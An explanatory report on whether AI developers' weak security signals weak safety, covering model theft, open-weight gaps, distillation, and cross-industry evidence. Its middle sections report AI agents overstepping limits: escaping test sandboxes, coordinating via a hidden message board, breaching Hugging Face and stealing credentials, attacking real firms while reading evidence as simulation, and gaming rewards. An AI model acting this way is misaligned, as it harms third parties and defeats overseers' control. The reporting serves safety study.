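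In August 2026 the trial judge threw out all seven counts of economic espionage but upheld seven counts of stealing trade secrets. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The acquittals undercut the Justice Department's earlier statement about whom Ding meant to help. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding got a year minus a day and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his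 business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In another case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, a rival American company. These are allegations rather than court findings. Both this case and Ding's concern know-how, which is valuable to a competitor but much less useful to a criminal than a working model. The Ding trial produced little sign that anyone had built anything with the more than two thousand stolen pages.

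### How far behind are the free models?

A thief gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the best open model. Researchers usually measure this difference in time, by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months since January 2026.

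These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely explanation is that some developers, deliberately or not, train their models on the public questions.

The gap between models can also be much larger in one dangerous skill than it is on average. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The test measures how close a model comes to turning each flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reports that leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 did better than the earlier open model GLM-5.2 but scored far below the American models and failed at the hardest levels. It did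 not refuse to help with the attacks, so nobody would need to remove its safeguards. Stealing one of the American models would have helped a criminal break into browsers much more than a gap of "a few months" suggests.

Half a year also gives defenders useful time. While only closed models have a new hacking skill, their developers can block attackers and let software companies use the skill to find and repair flaws. AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder. Theft could immediately end whatever time remains. Defenders could lose even more time if the thief got a model before its release, because published comparisons measure the gap from the closed model's release date.

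### Copying a model by using it

A rival may not have to break in, because it can use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to paying customers. Developers have good reasons to distil their own models, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that American security agencies call the technique legitimate. The agencies object to companies that distil a competitor's model through fake accounts and disguised traffic.

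Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach through legitimate use. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek. By April the White House was warning of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

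The most detailed charges came in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the allegations against each, including that Moonshot drew millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Some operators asked a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can reveal reasoning that its developer hides from customers. They sent requests through resellers that removed identifying details, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

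The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The American developers have an obvious interest in explaining their rivals' success this way. The details about methods and particular models make the whole account hard to dismiss, but they don't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from copying.

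If the agencies are even partly right, competitors can get a good part of a leading model's value without stealing its weights, so theft by a rival would add less harm. But distillation can copy only what appears in the model's answers. Closed models often refuse to write attacks on software, so a company that copied their answers would collect few examples of them. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest exploits, and The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible explanation for its results. Someone who stole the weights would also get the abilities that a closed model's refusals block.

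Defences against distillation also have drawbacks. The agencies suggested that providers quietly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objects that if a provider suspects the wrong person, an ordinary customer will get worse answers without knowing it.

### An example with numbers

A rough formula for the harm that theft adds in a year is

added harm = *p* × *m* × *h*

where *p* is the chance that someone steals the model in that year, *m* is the number of months until a free model can do the same things, and *h* is the extra harm per month that the stolen copy makes possible in the meantime. The lead of six months in the table is in line with the current estimates for hacking. All the other numbers are invented.

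| Model | Chance of theft per year (*p*) | Months ahead of free models (*m*) | Extra harm per month (*h*) | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 10% | 6 | $50 million | $30 million |
| Leading model, better guarded | 2% | 6 | $50 million | $6 million |
| Lesser model, badly guarded | 50% | 2 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Model no better than free ones | 90% | 0 | $0 | $0 |

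Thieves are five times as likely to get the badly guarded lesser model as the leading one, but its theft adds only a third as much expected harm. An outsider who ranked these developers by their security alone would put them in almost the wrong order. The last developer has dreadful security, and a theft of its weights would make no difference to what criminals can do. (It might still lose its customers' data, which is bad for other reasons.)

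The result for the leading model ranges from $20 million if the gap is four months to $50 million if it is ten. It is far more sensitive to *h*, which nobody knows. Suppose the model could help someone make a biological weapon, creating a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe in each month after a theft. Then *h* is $1 billion a month, and the added harm rises to $600 million a year. Two people who agree about the company's security and the free models could therefore differ twentyfold in their estimates of the danger if only one of them takes the biological risk seriously.

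The formula also leaves out the lost time for safety work. If a theft would push the leader into a hasty release with an expected cost of $100 million, a 10 per cent annual chance of theft adds another $10 million a year. In addition, *p* combines the chances of theft by different thieves. A careful estimate would treat the state, the gang and the rival separately, since each would do a different amount of harm with the same file.

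### When the developer publishes the weights

Stealing a model adds no danger once its developer has made the weights public. The developer still has to protect the model until release, and afterwards it has to make sure that nobody swaps the official download for a sabotaged version. But the main question is whether it should have published the weights at all. RAND advises deciding this by asking whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

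The same formula works for release, with *p* set at 100 per cent and *m* as the number of months until someone else publishes an equally able model. That wait can be short. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which now leads the open models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Kimi K3 led the other open models on that index for about a month at most, so Moonshot could argue that withholding it would have achieved little.

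Every developer can make that argument, though, and if they all act on it, free models will keep improving. Theft adds little danger when free models are close behind, but they are close behind because developers keep releasing them, which lets criminals download what they would otherwise have to steal. Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks for this reason, Newsroom America reports. Governments have limited options once a model is published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points.

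There is still a good case for open models. Users can run them on their own machines, adapt them, and usually pay less. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they keep power over AI from concentrating in a few hands. Letting three or four companies decide who may use the best models, and for what, has dangers that an estimate of the harm from theft leaves out.

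Open models can also help defenders. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to analyse the logs of the attack. Anthropic's closed models refused to help, presumably because the logs looked like hacking material. Their safeguards hindered the victim, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 instead.

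Hedlin accepts that open models are risky but wants the United States to build safer ones, because most of the capable ones now come from China and people will use them regardless. This is sensible if the safeguards in an open model can be made hard to remove, but most current safeguards aren't. Commercial interests complicate the debate on both sides. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more American open models, sells the chips that people run them on.

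The case for releasing a model is strongest when the model is only slightly better than those already free, and weakest when it would give everyone a new and dangerous ability. A developer can't know which kind of model it has without testing it before release. If a developer releases its models, those tests give outsiders much better evidence of how careful it is than its server security does.

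## Does weak security make a developer more likely to lose control of its own models?

Weak security makes a developer more likely to lose control of a model, meaning that the model acts against the developer's intentions and the developer fails to prevent or stop it. Companies increasingly run their models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent trying to get something it shouldn't have needs much the same things as a thief: a password for the right system, a connection to it, and some time before anyone interferes. Weak security makes all of these easier to get. How much this raises the risk depends on how often the developer's models try to get things they shouldn't have.

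### Defences that work on thieves and models alike

A login that opens only one system limits the damage anyone can do by misusing it. If an AI agent's password opens only a software library, a misbehaving agent can get no further with it than a thief could. Separating systems from one another also helps, because a break-in at the test machines then doesn't give access to the model weights.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes of both kinds, most of which the company made before the summer of 2026. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This block can stop a spy from sending the weights out or an agent from reaching a third party's website.

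Logs and alarms don't block anything by themselves. Someone has to understand the warning and have the authority to stop the work. With agents, that person may have to act quickly, since agents can run day and night and a developer may be running thousands of them.

The number of runs matters a great deal. Suppose that *a* is the chance that a model tries to leave its test environment in a single run, and *f* is the chance that the defences fail when it tries. Over *n* independent runs,

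chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − *a* × *f*)ⁿ

If a model tried to escape once in a thousand runs and the defences failed once in a hundred tries (both rates are invented), the chance of an escape in any one run would be one in 100,000. Over 141,006 test runs, the number covered by Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the chance of at least one escape would be about 76 per cent. It would fall to about 13 per cent if the defences failed a tenth as often, or if training made the model try a tenth as often. The calculation understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that runs are independent, and they aren't if one agent can tell the others how it got out, as agents at OpenAI did.

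### How OpenAI's models got out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

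OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed. It responded by leaving a note for other agents in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, until the service had become a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

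On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board. The people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

The agents' heavy use brought the service down on 4 July. Staff then found that it had been under outside control, took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response still did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the on-call staff had come across it a week earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

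The agents were looking for answers to the test. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might be hosting the answers, and on 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that were already publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines behind its live service. They took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

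Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because agents had also attacked OpenAI itself. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving internal accounts. By 14:43, agents had got into a store of passwords and keys and read 956 of them, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realized they were investigating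 the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI then encrypted the research model and barred researchers from using it, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of models derived from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Under the new rules for the most severe alarms, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like that would probably have ended the test on 27 June.

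### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests run with a partner, Irregular. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

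Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published software with malicious code hidden in it, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing.

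At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It withdrew that view in September, when it published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, varying the evidence that the environment was real. Clearer evidence hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

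Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

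Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This should prevent a repeat in those tests, whatever the model is inclined to do. The restriction is less useful as a general remedy, because many customers want an agent so that it can do things on the web for them.

### Where the overlap ends

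Britain's AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5's hacking skills. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model misused access that AISI had chosen to give it, not access left open by a security mistake.

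An agent in that position is more like a dishonest or overzealous employee than an outside attacker. At OpenAI, agents built their first message board with a shared login that the company had issued to them, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's case studies of models that act against a user's instructions likewise include altering records and hiding a change to code, which an insider with ordinary access could do. The relevant defences are therefore those used against insiders, such as narrow permissions and a colleague's approval for sensitive steps.

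Models are in some ways harder to guard against than employees. A company can interview a new engineer and check references, but Anthropic concedes that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Every copy of a model has also had the same training, so copies may vary less than colleagues do. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked the same company in four separate runs. But copies don't always behave alike. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, reasoned that the others were plainly hacking, and refused to join in.

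Even good monitoring can fail when a model gives a plausible explanation for its actions. Anthropic tested some newly built monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, on the records of its incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led them to treat it as simulated too. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch such behaviour reliably.

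Security also doesn't address why a model tries to get out. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to the original, copied it and received the reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The test made matters worse because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents already had the answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they had found it.

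Anthropic has experimental evidence for the same cause. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would give advice on making biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment makes it a good deal more likely that flawed training caused the real incidents, though it doesn't prove it.

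A developer with excellent security but careless training would therefore have a model that keeps looking for ways to escape, and the developer would be relying on its security to stop every attempt. In the formula, *f* can make up for a large *a* only while *f* stays small, and *f* is likely to grow as models get better at hacking.

### Weak locks, missed warnings or a shared problem?

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is a clear case of weak security causing harm, although Anthropic says that its "internal security posture" played no part because the opening was in a partner's environment. That is fair as far as its own servers go, but Anthropic chose the partner, sent it unreleased models with their safeguards off, and admits that it could have checked the connections before the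 tests began. In the same document, Anthropic calls the incidents a failure of operational security.

Weak security alone is harder to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, which could happen to a careful company. Still, OpenAI's first public statement called the environment "highly isolated", although the isolation depended heavily on one service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI now accepts that it needs several barriers that don't fail together. Two years earlier, RAND had called for independent layers of this kind to protect model weights.

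OpenAI's handling of the warnings is more revealing. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May, on-call staff let a test continue in June, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI largely agrees, and says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Such signs look more obvious in hindsight than they did among the other alarms of a busy month, and OpenAI's staff did investigate and repair what they found. But the company had the information it needed and did not get it to the people who could have acted on it. The same weakness could affect a safety test as easily as a server, so this gives some support to the idea that poor security is a sign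 of wider problems.

OpenAI missed more warnings than Anthropic, but that doesn't show it was more careless, because Anthropic had fewer alarms to miss. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact, and the January incident went unnoticed until August. A company that doesn't monitor its tests at all will have no alarms to miss and no incidents to report.

Anthropic's case also shows that a serious security effort can miss the source of the trouble. In April 2026 the company made hardening its defences a company-wide priority, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It now says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners. An outsider grading how well Anthropic protected its model weights that spring might have given it a higher mark than before without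 learning about the open connection at Irregular.

Sabin reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Because three leading developers were affected in one summer, an escape is weak evidence that any one of them is unusually reckless. It is better evidence that test environments across the industry had not kept up with the capabilities of the models being tested. Comparing the companies on safety in general requires other evidence ("Do AI developers with weaker security also do worse on safety?").

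### Models that stay inside the company

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for the public, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. There is a good argument that such a model needs more protection than one with millions of users.

Customers receive a model with filters, monitoring and standing instructions to stay within bounds, but OpenAI had not extended all of these safeguards to its internal tests. In later OpenAI tests of the same kind, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

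An internal model may also be more capable than any model on sale. It starts closer to what the company most needs to protect, because a research agent already runs on the developer's network and a customer's agent would first have to break in.

Public models do face a danger that internal ones mostly don't, because some of their users are criminals. Guarding test models as heavily as public ones also has a practical drawback. Testers measuring how well a model can hack have to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, or they will underestimate its ability. The same applies to instructions to behave, but much less to containment and monitoring, which don't change the model's abilities. Monitoring is harder to use during training, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it might learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic says it modified its monitor for training with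 this in mind.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of its newer Astra, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. Public rules may adapt more slowly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

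A model outside its developer's control can also make theft easier. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used the credentials they had taken to change the company's network, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Customer data was unaffected, but a spy looking for a way in might have found one that the agents had created.

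## In other industries, do careless security and careless safety go together?

The leading AI developers are few and young, so their record can't settle whether careless security usually goes with careless safety. Older industries offer more evidence. Researchers have looked for patterns of misconduct across hundreds of companies. In 2004, the director of an American weapons laboratory stopped nearly all its work because he believed that missing secrets and an injured student had the same cause. The evidence suggests a link, but it is weak and depends on which kinds of carelessness one compares.

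### Shared causes

The same leaders set the budgets for a company's security team and its safety testers, so a chief executive who thinks precautions hurt sales will probably underfund both. Haste can also damage both security and safety, since an engineer rushing to meet a release date may skip a test and leave a password in the code. And both depend on staff who report problems. If a technician loses a bonus for admitting to a spill, colleagues will hesitate to admit losing a key.

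After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the idea of a "safety culture", meaning the attitudes that lead an organisation to give safety the attention it deserves. The idea of a "security culture" came later. In the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, that group and a second group of advisers observe that the same leaders shape both cultures, normally through one management system, and that both need staff who ask questions, work rigorously and talk openly with one another.

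This is the judgement of experienced people, who did not measure how often good safety and good security occur together. They also report that the industry has historically handled the two mostly separately, and they urge it to build one culture that covers both. They would have little reason to urge this if safe plants automatically became secure.

### Separate skills and competing aims

Safety engineers mostly worry about accidents, such as worn parts, floods and human error, while security staff worry about people who look for the weakest point and change their plans when they find it guarded. A company can easily hire a good team for one job and a mediocre team for the other. Anthropic's big security effort in the spring of 2026 overlooked the company's own safety evaluations, which shows that a company can handle one better than the other even when its leaders are paying attention.

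Security work depends partly on safety skills. A nuclear plant has to protect the equipment whose sabotage could release radiation, and according to the IAEA's advisers, only safety experts can identify that equipment in a complex system. A plant with poor safety analysis would therefore have trouble knowing what to guard. Safety work depends much less on security, since a safety engineer can study a worn pipe without help from the guards.

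Safety and security sometimes conflict. The advisers note that openness is essential to safety, while security often requires secrecy. Engineers can learn from a fault at another plant only if they are told about it, but a published description might also help a saboteur. According to IAEA lecture slides, barriers meant to delay intruders can also slow down emergency crews and hinder escaping staff. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, tells companies to set up ways of resolving such conflicts.

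Safety and security can conflict, so weak security can result from concern for safety. A manager who leaves an extra exit unlocked so that workers can escape a fire also makes the building easier to enter. An outsider who saw only the unlocked door might wrongly conclude that the manager was careless about safety.

### Who bears the loss?

Companies also have different reasons for the two kinds of precaution. Guarding trade secrets protects a company's own profits, while much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on customers or strangers. Control Engineering's *What OSHA can teach us about cybersecurity* cites research by Loeb and colleagues finding that corporations set their security budgets by weighing their own costs and benefits, and that they spend less than would be best overall.

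Safety can also be bad for business. Oregon State University describes a study of more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years, which compared their survival with their records of injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least three days. Providing a safe workplace generally made an organisation less likely to survive. The study concerned workers rather than the public, but it suggests that a company under pressure may have a selfish reason to spend less on safety, though it would still have one to protect its designs from theft.

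This difference in motives makes weak security more revealing than good security. Selfishness can't explain why a company would leave its own trade secrets exposed, since doing so harms the company. It is probably incompetent or in a hurry, and either fault could also harm its safety work, though it may instead have judged, perhaps correctly, that nobody wants to steal from it. Good security shows that a company can look after its own interests, which a thoroughly selfish company would also do. Secret weapons programmes are an extreme example of tight security around dangerous work.

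The size of the effect depends on how common weak security is. Suppose a firm has good security exactly when it is well run, and makes safe products only if it is well run and also cares about outsiders. Suppose too that half of firms care about outsiders, whether or not they are well run. The table shows what this would mean for 100 firms.

| | 20 of 100 firms are badly run | 80 of 100 firms are badly run |
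|---|---|---|
| Share of all firms with unsafe products | 60% | 90% |
| Share among firms with weak security | 100% | 100% |
| Share among firms with good security | 50% | 50% |

When few firms are badly run, finding weak security at a firm raises the chance that its products are unsafe from 60 to 100 per cent, while finding good security lowers it only to 50. When most firms are badly run, an outsider who finds weak security learns little that wasn't already likely, and would learn more from finding good security. Real firms are messier, and a badly run one may get lucky. Still, AI developers can resemble either column, depending on the attacker. They resemble the right-hand column if the attacker is a top intelligence service, which hardly any of them could stop, and the left-hand column if it is an amateur.

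The argument about self-interest is also weaker for some kinds of security than for others. When a shop loses its customers' card numbers, the customers suffer much of the harm, so protecting the numbers is partly a way of looking after other people. Much of the research on companies uses breaches of this kind.

### What company records show

The most direct test, *Too Good to Be True* (D'Arcy, Adjerid and colleagues, 2020), combined public records of data breaches with outside assessments of how responsibly companies behaved towards society. Firms rated poorly on responsibility were no more likely than others to suffer a breach. The data covered 189 firms from 2005 to 2010, according to *Firms perceived to fake social responsibility become targets for hackers, study shows* (Roddel, 2020). Corey Angst, one of the researchers, told Roddel that the lack of a link was the most surprising result.

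The study did find a higher risk of breaches among firms that did good works outside their main business, such as philanthropy or recycling, and the extra risk was concentrated in those that also behaved badly in other areas. The researchers think that hackers notice the hypocrisy and punish it. If they are right, a count of breaches reflects how much hackers want to attack a company as well as how good its defences are. An obscure firm with terrible security might never appear in the data, so the null result is weaker evidence against a link than it seems.

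Two other studies did find a connection. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), in *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, examined 271 American breaches between 2004 and 2012. Breaches were less likely at socially responsible companies, and at companies with smaller boards and more financial expertise. Board size and financial expertise have more to do with competent management than with kindness, which fits the idea that good management helps with several things at once.

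Zhu, Tuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Preemptive and Curative Solution to Mitigate Data Breaches*, separated a company's treatment of the groups closest to it, such as employees, from its good works for the wider world. The good works did nothing to prevent breaches. Companies that treated their closest groups moderately well had fewer breaches than those that treated them poorly, but treating them very well did not reduce breaches further. If the pattern is general, an outsider could learn something from conspicuous neglect of these groups, but almost nothing from the difference between decent and excellent treatment, and nothing from a charity programme.

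Even a reliable correlation between bad conduct and breaches might not come from carelessness. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing on the fundamentals?*, argue that irresponsible companies provoke deliberate acts by both employees and outside hackers. For example, an underpaid engineer might leak a file out of anger even if the company's security team had done everything right. The company's bad conduct would then have caused the breach, but the breach would not be evidence of how its managers run security.

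None of these studies measured whether a company's products were safe. Social performance ratings combine different things, so a firm that treats its staff well but sells a dangerous machine could still get a decent score.

Research on fraud comes closer to the common-cause argument because it traces misconduct to the people in charge. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, compared what executives did outside work with errors and fraud in their companies' accounts. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a record of legal infractions were more likely to commit fraud. In a 2011 draft of the study, fraud was about 120 per cent more likely at firms whose chief executive had such a record, according to Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*.

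Even after an increase of 120 per cent, the risk of fraud may still be low, because it may have been small to begin with. If one in 100 firms with a law-abiding chief executive had a fraud (an invented figure), then about two in 100 would have one under a chief executive with a record. Anyone who accused every firm in the second group would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. A chief executive's record is therefore a good reason to examine the accounts more closely, but not to assume fraud.

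The same researchers also looked at executives who owned luxury goods. These executives were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but Smith (2010), in *CEO Ethics and Lavish Lifestyles*, reports that chief executives with expensive tastes presided over looser controls, with more fraud by other insiders and more honest mistakes in the accounts. Both the fraud and the mistakes became more likely during the chief executive's time in office. This is some evidence that the leader was loosening the controls, since we would expect a company that had always been lax to stay about as lax. It also shows how one attitude at the top might lead to mistakes by people in quite different departments, as the common-cause argument requires, although all the mistakes in this study were in accounting.

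Financial pressure is another possible common cause. The accounting researcher Aneesh Raghunandan found that firms tend to commit financial misconduct and wage theft, such as failing to pay for overtime, at the same time. He suggests that this is because underpaying workers saves a firm money immediately, while other kinds of misconduct may take longer to affect its results (*How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). Firms also seemed to commit more wage theft and more worker-safety violations when they risked missing an earnings target.

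If pressure is the main cause, misconduct in one area is better evidence of a company's present circumstances than of its permanent character. A company that is careful in good years might become careless when a competitor overtakes it. Weak security would then give outsiders more reason to distrust safety work done in the same months than work done three years earlier.

### Two disks and a laser

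Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico does research on nuclear weapons, so both its secrets and its experiments are dangerous. On 7 July 2004 its staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. On 16 July the director, Pete Nanos, suspended all but critical work. The Scientist's *Los Alamos science on hold* reports that even the cafeterias closed.

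Nanos said that both incidents had the same root cause, a failure across the whole institution to follow procedures. Some of his reasons appear in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. The laboratory had also recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in the 2002 fiscal year.

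Most low-risk work resumed within weeks of the suspension, but the last activities did not fully restart until May 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost of the suspension at $121 million, while the agency that oversees it calculated an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate, because the laboratory hadn't tracked how its employees spent their time. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety and Security Breaches at Los Alamos Nuclear Lab* reports that the laboratory suspended 23 workers over the two incidents and that five of them lost their jobs.

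Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) describes reports circulating by mid-August that the disks had never existed. According to AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005), the Department of Energy confirmed this in January 2005, and a separate FBI investigation reached the same conclusion. Someone had entered inventory numbers for two disks that were never made. According to GAO, the responsible employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake.

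So the more alarming of the two incidents was a bookkeeping error, and no secrets had left the building. The error still reflects badly on the laboratory, because an institution that can't tell a lost disk from one that never existed might also overlook a real theft. According to SpaceWar, the government cut the fee of the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, by $5.8 million for the weaknesses the search exposed. The falsified records are also consistent with the strongest part of Nanos's case. If staff hid both a paperwork error and the circumstances of an injury, then an unwillingness to report mistakes affected both security and safety at the laboratory.

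It is harder to show that Los Alamos was unusually careless. In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, Holian (2004), a physicist who had worked there for 32 years, compared injury rates at several government laboratories. He found that Los Alamos's safety record over the previous decade was no worse than the other two weapons laboratories', and better for serious accidents. He added that Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and an Energy Department office in Albuquerque had also reported classified media missing within the year before he wrote, and that nobody had blamed a "cowboy culture" there.

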